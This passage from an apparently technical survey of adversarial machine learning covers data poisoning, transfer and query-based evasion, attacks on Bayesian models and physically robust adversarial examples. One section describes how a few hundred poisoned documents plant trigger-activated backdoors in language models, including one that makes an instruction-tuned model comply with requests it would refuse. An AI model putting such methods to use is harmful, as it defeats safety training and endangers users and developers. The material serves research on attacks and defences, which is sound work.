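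On 657 programs from 2013, the attack stalled before it had merged all the clusters, but the distance between the clusterings still reached 250. The maximum for the 329 programs in the attacked half is about 328, so a distance of 250 means that about 58% of all pairs of programs had changed between "same cluster" and "different clusters". Biggio and colleagues suspect that the attack stalled because the newer programs gave the attacker fewer features to work with. The newer programs had only slightly fewer features, 78 against 85, so the structure of the data probably mattered too.

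The 2014 study switched off an approximation that Malheur can use for large collections. The attacks depend on single linkage, where one well-placed point can join two clusters. Algorithms that compare averages may resist them better, but neither study tested any.

### Number or share in large language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need many more poisoned documents to reach the same share.

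In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered throughout, and the team trained each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

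The attack installed a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

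The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model, when trained on its standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest. Their share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the result.

Further experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, although packing many of them into the same batch made each less effective. They suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

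They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. According to a formula the team fitted to its results, an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger, though the team warns that other formulas could fit equally well. The learning rate mattered more. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

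A simple linear model suggests why the amount of clean data could matter so little. Suppose one feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and no clean example contains the trigger. Clean examples then say nothing about that feature's weight $v$. If $m$ poisoned examples all call for $v=1$ and regularisation pulls it towards 0, training minimises $m(v-1)^2+\lambda v^2$, which gives

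$$v=\frac{m}{m+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, ten poisoned examples give 0.5 and ninety give 0.9, however many clean examples there are. Real language models share their weights between inputs, so this is only an analogy. The result also assumes that training minimises the summed loss. If training minimised the average loss with a fixed regularisation weight, more clean data would weaken the poison.

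The study tested fixed attacks and did not choose the poisoned documents by solving the bilevel problem, which would take a great deal of computing resources. Plain unrolling of 1,000 training steps for the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 26 terabytes just to store the weights at two bytes each. The success with 250 documents therefore shows that an attacker needs at most 250 for this behaviour in this setting, but the failure with 100 does not show that a better-designed set of 100 would also fail.

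It is also unclear whether such backdoors would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English almost eliminated it. These were small-scale imitations of the safety training that commercial models receive, and earlier studies have reached conflicting results on whether backdoors survive such training. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters, and both pretraining behaviours were easy to learn. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in a particular situation might require more examples.

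### Why the attacker's aim matters

The results for the resistant digit network and the poisoned language models are consistent because the attackers had different goals. An indiscriminate attacker has to change the model's answers on ordinary inputs, where clean examples counteract the poison. In the one-weight example, a poisoning point at $x_c=2$ lowers the weight from 1 to 0.25. With ten times as much clean data, the same point lowers it only to 0.86. A backdoor involves inputs that rarely appear in clean data, so little counteracts the poison.

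Attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs can also work without a trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes bilevel attacks as highly effective whether the designer trains a whole network or retrains only part of an existing one. The later survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have also used bilevel optimisation to place triggers in models that learn from unlabelled data.

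The evidence for targeted attacks on deep networks is therefore stronger than for indiscriminate ones. A designer who measures only average accuracy could miss a targeted attack. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on seven standard language tests, no score differed by more than one percentage point.

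## Attacking a target that is not fully known

An attacker who is unsure of the target maximises the expected gain under the belief $\mu$, which in general is an integral:

$$G(A')=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}[g(A';\theta)]=\int g(A';\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)$$

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a neural network, because the weights alone may number in the millions. Attackers therefore replace $\mu$ with something simpler, compute an attack on that, and hope the attack transfers to the real target.

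### Approximating the belief

The simplest replacement is a single surrogate model. A richer one is a posterior distribution, which gives each setting of the weights a probability given the training data. The richest replacement in the table also covers several kinds of model, such as linear classifiers and neural networks, and gives each kind $\mathcal M_k$ a probability $\pi_k$.

| What replaces $\mu$ | What the attacker maximises | Error that remains |
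|---|---|---|
| One surrogate $\hat\theta$ | $g(A';\hat\theta)$ | Every relevant difference between surrogate and target |
| $K$ separately trained surrogates | $\frac1K\sum_k g(A';\theta_k)$ | Sampling error, and bias if the surrogates are not typical of possible targets |
| $M$ draws from a posterior over one model's weights | $\frac1M\sum_i g(A';\theta_i)$ | Sampling error, a poor approximation to the posterior, and the omission of other kinds of model |
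| Several kinds of model with probabilities $\pi_k$ | $\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathbb E[g(A';\theta)\mid\mathcal M_k]$ | Sampling error, wrong probabilities, and kinds of model that the attacker left out |

More computing power reduces only the sampling error. An attacker with one surrogate can solve the problem for $\hat\theta$ exactly and still misjudge the gain from $A'$ by $g(A';\hat\theta)-G(A')$.

### Why attacks look better on their own surrogates

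Sample-average approximation replaces an expectation with the average over a finite number of draws. If the attack is chosen before the draws are made, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. For example, if an attack would succeed against 60% of possible targets, its measured success rate is typically off by about 10 percentage points with 25 random surrogates and about 5 with 100.

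The attacker does not choose the attack in advance, however, but picks whichever one has the highest average on the draws. This average is at least as high as that of the truly best attack on the same draws, which is correct on average. The winning average therefore overstates what any attack can achieve:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{A'}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M g(A';\theta_i)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{A'}G(A').$$

The earlier example with two candidate models shows the size of the effect. With a budget of 1.1, an attack can evade Model 1 or Model 2 but not both, and the attacker believes the target is Model 1 with probability 0.6. Suppose the attacker samples surrogates according to this belief and attacks whichever model comes up more often.

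| Surrogates drawn | Mean success on the surrogates | Mean success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the attacker draws only one surrogate, the attack always works on that surrogate but works on the target only if the two match, which has probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. The attacker treats the draw as if it revealed the target, so the apparent success rate of 1 exceeds the best achievable rate of 0.6 by exactly the value of perfect information.

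The number of draws needed grows slowly with the number of attacks the attacker considers. If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that any of $N$ attacks has a sample average wrong by more than $t$ after $M$ draws is at most $2Ne^{-2Mt^2}$. To keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the attacker needs 738 draws for one attack and about 3,500 for a million. The chosen attack is then at most 0.1 worse than the best of the million.

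An attacker can get an unbiased estimate of the finished attack's expected gain under $\mu$ by testing it on surrogates that were not used to choose it. Drawing new surrogates at every step of the search also helps, since the attack cannot overfit to a fixed set. Neither method corrects an error in $\mu$, because the new surrogates are also drawn from it.

### What makes an attack transfer

When an attacker uses only one surrogate, success depends on how closely it resembles the target in the directions that matter. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work this out for small changes, where the loss is roughly linear. Let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ the target's. With a Euclidean budget $B$, the attacker moves the full distance along $\nabla\hat\ell$, and the target's loss rises by approximately

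$$B\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2}=B\,R\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2\|\nabla\ell\|_2}.$$

An attacker with perfect knowledge would achieve $B\|\nabla\ell\|_2$, so $R$, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. In the two-model example the gradients are perpendicular, so an attack computed on one model has no effect on the other. The average model's gradient has a cosine of 0.83 with Model 1's and 0.55 with Model 2's, so attacking the average model lowers both scores, but neither by the full amount.

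Besides gradient size and alignment, Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on different data from the same source. If the loss varies a lot, the search may end at a point that looks good only because of the particular training set.

They tested these ideas on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target was trained on 5,900 images, and the attacker had another 5,900 and sent no queries. They repeated the experiment ten times. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex version and a simple one, mostly by changing the regularisation strength. Attacks built on the simple surrogates transferred better on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every algorithm tested. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the attacker's images worked about as well as those trained on all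 of them. Gradient alignment correlated with how much of the white-box damage survived the transfer to the target.

How well attacks transferred to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, depended heavily on the feasible domain. Changes of small Euclidean size, computed on other models, fooled the forests easily. For example, one tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the Android malware data, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, the forests were much more robust because an attack that changes few features is unlikely to affect all the trees.

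In poisoning, the best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target. The experiments used 500 clean training images and up to 125 added poisoning points. High variability did not hurt in these experiments, and it helped for support vector machines. In a smaller test on photographs of faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly. The advice to choose simple surrogates is therefore well supported for evasion but not for poisoning.

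Some poisoning attacks did more damage when computed on a surrogate than when computed on the target itself. As with evasion, this means the white-box search got stuck in a local optimum. Smoother surrogates can make the search easier.

### Drawing surrogates from a distribution

Training many neural networks takes a lot of compute. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, train one and treat its weights as the centre of a distribution. At each step of the attack, they draw new surrogates by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. With $\sigma=0$, this is the ordinary attack on one surrogate.

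Noise can ruin a network, so the method also fine-tunes the centre until even the worst nearby weights classify well. In one test with 100 draws, this raised the worst network's accuracy from 90.59% to 91.91%. Another version uses the way the weights moved during training to learn how much each weight should vary.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on small colour photographs, with each colour value changed by at most 4/255. The surrogates were all versions of the ResNet-18 network, and the targets had six other designs.

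| Surrogate | VGG-19 | PyramidNet | Mean of six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37.51 | 12.70 | 43.06 |
| Random weights, no fine-tuning | 52.30 | 19.61 | 57.36 |
| Random weights, fine-tuned | 78.80 | 41.50 | 78.98 |
| Random weights, fine-tuned, learned spread | 85.10 | 48.93 | 83.38 |

Averaging over noisy copies of an existing network added 14 points, and fine-tuning added almost 22 more, so changing the surrogates helped more than integrating over them. The 14 points are slightly overstated because they come from the noise level ($\sigma=0.012$) that worked best on these same targets, and a real attacker could not have tested noise levels on them in advance.

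On larger photographs, Li and colleagues compared their method, which draws surrogates by varying the weights of a single architecture, with attacks on a fixed set of four architectures. Against seven targets, their method succeeded 92.21% of the time, while the fixed set succeeded 46.58% of the time, or 57.52% with an improved search. Fine-tuning also contributed to their method's result, so the comparison doesn't prove that varying the weights matters more than varying the architecture. Combining the two kinds of variation raised the success rate to 93.69%. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the method by varying the surrogates' inputs as well as their weights.

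Li and colleagues treat minimising the true label's average probability as equivalent to maximising the average loss. The two are exactly equivalent only if the loss falls linearly with the probability, and cross-entropy does not. Suppose there are two labels and two surrogates. One altered image gives the true label a probability of 0.4 under both surrogates, so it fools both. Another gives it 0.9 and 0.01, so it fools only one. Minimising the average probability favours the first image (0.4 against 0.455), but maximising the average cross-entropy favours the second (2.36 against 0.92). An attacker who averages cross-entropy may therefore waste effort on surrogates that are already wrong.

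### When the target has a posterior of its own

The defender can also have a posterior, as in the Bayesian models mentioned earlier, which average their predictions over it. This posterior is part of $\theta$ and is separate from the attacker's uncertainty about the target.

Arce and colleagues attack such systems in two ways. In a point attack, the attacker wants an average prediction to reach a chosen value $t$. Let $h(x',y)$ be the quantity of interest if the outcome is $y$, and let $p(w\mid D)$ be the defender's posterior given its training data $D$. The system reports

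$$m(x')=\mathbb E_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\,\mathbb E_{y\mid x',w}\big[h(x',y)\big],$$

and the attacker minimises $J(x')=(m(x')-t)^2$. The gradient is

$$\nabla J=2\,(m(x')-t)\,\nabla m(x'),\qquad \nabla m=\mathbb E\big[\nabla h+h\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x',w)\big].$$

The term with the logarithm is there because changing the input also changes which outcomes are likely.

Both $m$ and $\nabla m$ are expectations, so the attacker estimates each by sampling. If the attacker uses the same draws for both, their errors are correlated and the estimate of their product is wrong on average. Suppose the system predicts $wx'$, where $w$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the attacker wants a prediction of 1. At $x'=1$ the average prediction is 1 and the true gradient is 0. Using a single draw for both gives $2(0-1)\times0=0$ or $2(2-1)\times2=4$, with a mean of 2, so the attack tends to move away from the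 solution. Independent draws give 0, −4, 0 or 4 with equal probability, with a mean of 0.

Reusing a draw gives the wrong gradient, that of the expected squared error $\mathbb E[(wx'-1)^2]$, which is the objective discussed earlier for a system that uses a single unknown set of weights. This mistake treats the defender's averaging over weights as the attacker's uncertainty about them.

### Changing the whole prediction

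In the other attack, the attacker chooses an entire distribution $q(y)$ that the system should predict. This allows attacks on the system's confidence as well as on its best guess. The attacker minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the prediction, which is zero only if the two agree. The part that depends on $x'$ is $-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[\log p(y\mid x',D)]$, with gradient

$$-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\mathbb E_{w}[\nabla p(y\mid x',w)]}{\mathbb E_{w}[p(y\mid x',w)]}\right].$$

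Independent samples do not solve the problem, because the inverse of an average is not the average of the inverses. If $p(y\mid x',w)$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its mean is 0.5 and the correct inverse is 2. Estimating the inverse from one draw gives 10 or 1.11, with a mean of 5.56. Averaging two draws before inverting gives a mean of 3.78. The bias shrinks with more draws but never disappears.

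A multilevel estimator removes this bias by writing the correct value as an estimate from a few draws plus an infinite series of corrections. Each correction is the average change from doubling the number of draws. In the example, the series starts with 5.56, and the first correction is −1.78. The attacker picks one level $\ell$ at random with probability $\omega_\ell$, calculates only that term and divides it by $\omega_\ell$. The division gives rarely picked terms more weight, so on average the result equals the sum of the whole series. To keep each correction small, Arce and colleagues take the estimate from all the draws and subtract the mean of the estimates from the two halves.

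The cost stays finite if high levels are rare enough. With $M_0$ draws at the lowest level, twice as many at each higher one, and $\omega_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, the expected number of draws is

$$M_0\,\frac{1-2^{-\tau}}{1-2^{-(\tau-1)}}\qquad\text{for }\tau>1.$$

For $\tau=1.5$ this is about $2.2M_0$. With a larger $\tau$, the estimate requires less work but is noisier, because the attacker divides the rare corrections by smaller probabilities.

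The table shows the white-box results on three public datasets. The point attack was meant to move predictions to twice the average response in the training data, and its figures are typical distances from that target. The distribution attack was meant to quadruple the variance as well, and its figures are divergences. The budgets are Euclidean.

| Data | Point, no attack | Point, 0.2 | Point, 0.5 | Distribution, no attack | Distribution, 0.2 | Distribution, 0.5 |
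|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Building energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The attacks clearly work on these linear models. The slight rise from 0.82 to 0.89 is within the margin of error.

They also attacked a small neural network that predicted wine ratings from chemical measurements. An attack with a budget of 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a rating above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. Another network classified handwritten digits and could use its uncertainty to filter out images that were not digits. An attack with a budget of 0.5 raised its uncertainty about real digits so much that this filter became nearly useless. Lowering its uncertainty about images of letters was harder.

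An attacker can only raise uncertainty that depends on the input. With plenty of data, most of a linear model's uncertainty is noise in the outcome, which stays the same wherever the attacker moves the input. With ten training points, predictions were much less certain away from the data, and the attacks moved inputs there.

### Partial knowledge of a Bayesian target

Arce and colleagues then restricted what the attacker knew about the wine network. The attacker wanted to raise a wine's expected value from 1.4 to 3, so the error without an attack was about 1.6. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who did not know the network's architecture did as well as one with perfect knowledge. An attacker who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven features reduced the error to 0.43, and one who had only a third of the training data reduced it to 0.73. An attacker who knew only the seven least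 informative features reduced it to 1.36, which is too small a reduction to support describing the attack as "reasonably effective".

For attacks on the whole distribution, only the attacker with the least informative features did much worse than the white-box attacker. But in a separate test on artificial data, an attacker who had different training data and assumed a different prior found no successful attack on the distribution at any budget.

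The two tests probably conflict because the attacker's goals differed. In the wine test, the attacker wanted to raise the mean and widen the spread, and features that raise the mean tend to do so under any reasonable surrogate. In the artificial test, the attacker wanted to widen the spread without changing the mean. Doing this depends on where the defender's training points lie, which an attacker with different data does not know.

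The artificial test also has a problem with its scale. Arce and colleagues report that a Euclidean change of 0.2 raised the predicted mean from −0.5 to 1.9, but with the coefficients they describe, near −1 and 2, a change of that length can move the mean by at most $0.2\sqrt5\approx0.45$.

All these limited-knowledge attacks used a single surrogate. The paper also proposes, but does not test, an attacker who gives several models probabilities $\pi_k$, averages their predictions and attacks the result. For a point attack this solves the wrong problem. If model $k$ would report $m_k(x')$, the average prediction leads to

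$$\Big(\sum_k\pi_k m_k(x')-t\Big)^2,\qquad\text{while the attacker's expected loss is}\qquad \sum_k\pi_k\,(m_k(x')-t)^2.$$

Suppose two models are equally likely to be the real system and the attacker wants a prediction of 3. If the models predict 1 and 5 on one input, their average is 3, but the real system's prediction will be off by 2 whichever model it is. An input on which both predict 2.5 is better, because the prediction will be off by only 0.5. Averaging the predictions before computing the attacker's objective is correct only if the defender also averages them, or if the objective is linear in the prediction, as when it is the predicted probability of one outcome.

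### Queries as evidence

An attacker who can send inputs and see the answers does not have to keep the original belief. After answer $a$ to a query, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu(\theta\mid a)\propto\mu(\theta)\,\Pr(a\mid\text{query},\theta).$$

In the two-model example, the input $(-0.5,1)$ scores −0.5 under Model 1 and 1 under Model 2, so one query is enough to tell which model is the real one. At a budget of 1.1, knowing this raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 1.

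Noisy answers make it harder to decide whether to keep querying. Suppose each answer points to the right model 80% of the time. If the first answer points to Model 1, a second query on its own is worthless, because even a contrary answer would only return the belief in Model 1 to 0.6, and the attack would stay the same. If the first answer points to Model 2, a second query could change the attack and raises the chance of success from 0.73 to 0.80. The attacker should send it only if it costs less than the extra 0.07 is worth.

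An attack is also a query. The attacker can try the attack on Model 1 and, if it fails, switch to Model 2. This always succeeds if failures have no consequences. If the defender blocks the attacker with probability $b$ after each failure, the chance of success is $1-0.4b$. An attacker who first sends a harmless test query, and is blocked for it with probability $r$, succeeds with probability $1-r$. Testing first is better only when $r<0.4b$.

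Other researchers drop the probabilities and ask how many queries guarantee a nearly optimal evasion. Lowd and Meek answered this for linear classifiers. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010) extended the answer to classifiers for which either the malicious or the harmless inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The number of queries their algorithms need is polynomial in the number of features and the required accuracy.

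A simple case shows why so few queries can be enough. Suppose the malicious inputs form a convex set and the attacker's cost is the total change. All changes costing at most $C$ form a diamond with $2n$ corners, where $n$ is the number of features, and at each corner only one feature has changed. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag the whole diamond because the malicious set is convex, so no evasion costs $C$ or less. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs $C$. A binary search over $C$ then finds the lowest cost. With 100 features and costs between 1 and 1,000, ten rounds of at most 200 queries each find it to within 1%.

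The attacker never learns the shape of the boundary beyond those corners. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) notes that estimating the whole boundary is hard in general, and that the attacker's aim differs from that of active learning, where a learner chooses queries to build an accurate model. The attacker needs only enough information to pick a good attack.

This argument depends on measuring the attacker's cost by total change. If the cost is Euclidean distance instead, the corners guarantee only a ball of radius $C/\sqrt n$, which is a tenth of $C$ for 100 features. Nelson and colleagues likewise find that total change is the cost for which near-optimal evasion is generally efficient at every level of accuracy, whichever of the two sets is convex. The simple search above also assumes that the classifier returns consistent labels and does not change, and that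 nobody notices a few thousand strange inputs.

### Optimising for the hardest surrogate

Instead of averaging, an attacker can concentrate on the surrogate that resists most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe a compromise between the two. This is the work, also titled *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, whose attack fooled four digit classifiers at once in 90.16% of cases. For $K$ surrogates, the attacker solves

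$$\max_{x'\in\Omega(x)}\ \min_{v}\ \sum_{k=1}^K v_k\,g(x';\theta_k)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(v_k-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where the weights $v_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A very large $\gamma$ keeps them equal, which gives the ordinary average. With $\gamma=0$ all the weight goes to the surrogate on which the attack does worst. If the gains on two surrogates are 0.9 and 0.3, for instance, $\gamma=3$ gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and any $\gamma$ up to 0.6 puts everything on the harder one. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step for the input and one for the weights.

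The advantage over equal weights held under more than one kind of budget. The share of digit images that fooled all four classifiers rose from 69.12% to 95.31% under a Euclidean limit, and from 84.03% to 91.97% under a limit on the number of changed pixels. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) optimises a similar objective without gradients and again finds the largest improvement on the hardest case.

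Concentrating on the hardest case can lower the average. Wang and colleagues also looked for a single change that would fool a network on five digit images at once. Adjusting the weights raised the share of groups in which all five images fooled the network from 38.05% to 53.70%, but lowered the share of individual images that fooled it from 79.11% to 72.28%.

The tests with four classifiers measured success on the same four models that the attacker knew. The results therefore show how to attack several known models at once, not how to attack an unknown one. The weights $v_k$ measure how hard each surrogate is to fool, not how likely it is to be the target, so most of the effort can go to a hard surrogate that is unlikely to be the target.

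### Can an attacker justify a belief?

It is difficult to attack an unknown target without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, even if, as one might object, no attacker has good grounds for a particular $\mu$. Li and colleagues concede that the distribution of possible targets is nearly impossible to estimate, and they choose equal noise in all directions partly for that reason. But an attacker who trains one surrogate and trusts it acts as if $\mu$ were a point mass, the most extreme belief available, and one who weights five surrogates equally also assumes a distribution.

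A moderately wrong belief about the target causes the attacker a limited loss in expected gain. Suppose $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker believes the target's distribution is $\hat\mu$ when it is actually $\mu$. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of targets. Each attack's expected gain differs by at most $d$ between the two distributions, so the attack chosen under $\hat\mu$ is at most $2d$ worse than the best attack under $\mu$. In the two-model example, an attacker who believes 0.6 when the truth is 0.45 has $d=0.15$, so the loss is at most 0.30. The actual loss is 0.10, because the attack succeeds with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55. If the true probability is above 0.5, the attacker still chooses the best attack and loses nothing.

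The bound is useless if the attacker gives the real kind of target zero probability, because $d$ is then 1. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this mistake matters most in practice. They computed attacks on large photographs using only versions of an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on targets of increasingly different kinds. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with each colour value changed by at most 8/255.

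| Target | One surrogate | Random weights, fine-tuned, learned spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ten other convolutional networks (mean) | 27.69 | 91.33 |
| DeiT-B, a vision transformer | 5.92 | 43.53 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 4.70 | 21.66 |
| EfficientNet trained to resist attacks | 9.48 | 67.05 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 9.26 | 11.02 |

Averaging and fine-tuning more than tripled the success rate against ordinary convolutional networks but barely helped against the hardened ResNet-50, even though it has the same architecture as the surrogates. The hardened network would partly resist even an attacker who knew it completely, so the low success rate is not entirely due to the attacker's poor belief about the target. But a distribution over the weights of ordinary networks excludes networks trained to resist attacks, so drawing more surrogates from it cannot produce one.

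## Attacks that must survive random variation

An attacker who does not know which model a company uses can, at least in principle, find out. Nobody can find out in advance how the light will fall on an object when a camera photographs it. Some systems also add randomness of their own, by altering each input at random or by sampling their output. Even an attacker who knows such a system perfectly must choose the manipulation before the random draw $\omega$ takes place. The full problem therefore has two expectations:

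$$\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{\omega}\big[g(A';\theta,\omega)\big].$$

For a single attempt, both expectations affect the attacker's choice in the same way. They differ once the attacker can send queries or try again. In the earlier example, the budget is 1.1 and the two candidate models have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the company chose one model permanently, a single query can identify it, and the attack then always succeeds. If the system picks a model afresh for every input, a query shows only which model handled that query, and the best attack still succeeds with probability 0.6. Repeating the same attack, however, helps only when the system picks afresh. Three identical attacks then have a $1-0.4^3=0.936$ chance of at least one success, compared with 0.6 against the permanent model, where they all succeed or all fail.

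### Expectation over Transformation

Early physical attacks worked only over a narrow range of conditions. Printed adversarial images fooled a classifier when the camera faced the page almost squarely, and patterned spectacle frames fooled face recognition in head-on portraits. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the variation in the optimisation problem. Let $t$ be a random transformation with distribution $T$, such as a change of angle and lighting, and let $p_k$ be the probability the classifier gives to the label $k$ that the attacker wants. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, solves

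$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\log p_k(t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<B.$$

The constraint limits the average difference between camera images with and without the attack. This matters for solid objects, where the attacker controls a surface pattern but viewers see only a picture of the object from one side.

The distribution $T$ does not depend on $x'$, so the gradient of the expectation is the expectation of the gradient. The attacker can estimate it without bias by drawing $n$ transformations at each step:

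$$\nabla_{x'}\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\log p_k(t(x'))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_{x'}\log p_k(t_i(x')).$$

For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of points on the surface pattern, plus a constant, so $t(x')=M_tx'+b_t$. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose of $M_t$ gives the direction in which to change the pattern. Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 poses and, to save time, reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step. They replaced the constraint with a penalty on the average difference, measured in a colour space that roughly matches human perception.

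The logarithm makes the attacker concentrate on the worst views, so an attack that never works can score higher than one that sometimes does. Suppose there are two views and two labels. An attack that gives the target label a probability of 0.45 in both views fools the classifier in neither, and its mean log probability is −0.80. An attack that gives the target label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 fools the classifier in one view, but its mean log probability is lower, at −1.52.

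The tests used a standard image-recognition network that the attackers knew completely, with wanted labels chosen at random.

| Test | Views of each | Originals classified correctly | Attacked versions given the wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 70.0% | 96.4% |
| 200 patterns on ten solid shapes, simulated | 100 | 68.8% | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, wanted label "rifle" | 100 photographs | 100% | 82% |
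| 3D-printed baseball, wanted label "espresso" | 100 photographs | 100% | 59% |

The network recognised the attacked turtle in 2% of the photographs and the baseball in 10%. Its other errors were often close to the attacker's target label, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. These results prove that such objects exist, but two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works. The percentages also depend on where the team happened to stand, because they took the photographs while walking around the objects.

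Athalye and colleagues did not know the true distribution of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, so they used a rough simulation. Better measurements could correct errors in that simulation, but the variation would remain even if the attacker knew the distribution exactly.

### What variation costs the attacker

Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the input. A two-feature model shows why. Suppose the original input scores 1, the classifier's weight vector has length 1, and a random rotation by an angle $\alpha$ acts on the attacker's change before the change reaches the classifier. A change of length $B$ aimed at the middle of the range lowers the score by $B\cos\alpha$, so it succeeds only if $B\cos\alpha>1$. The table gives the best possible success probability when all angles in the range are equally likely.

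| Range of rotation | Budget 1.1 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 22.5° either way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 90° either way | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Any angle | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

If every angle is possible, no budget can raise the probability to one half, because half of the rotations turn the change into one that raises the score. Athalye and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, so the attacker can't affect what the classifier receives and the classifier can't recognise anything. Wider variation does not always hurt the attacker, since the added views may be easy to attack.

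### Measuring a randomised defence

A defender can create variation deliberately, for example by cropping, rotating or adding noise to each image before classifying it. A tester who calculates the gradient from one random draw gets the best direction for a draw that will not happen again. The tester has to average over draws, and too few draws make the defence look stronger than it is. Let $v$ be the variance of a one-draw gradient, summed over all features and divided by the squared length of the true average gradient. With $K$ draws and many features, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

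$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/K}}.$$

For $v=100$ this is 0.10 with one draw, 0.22 with five, 0.41 with twenty and 0.71 with a hundred. Near the starting point, an attack in the estimated direction achieves only that fraction of the possible effect. Taking many steps helps because the errors in different steps partly cancel.

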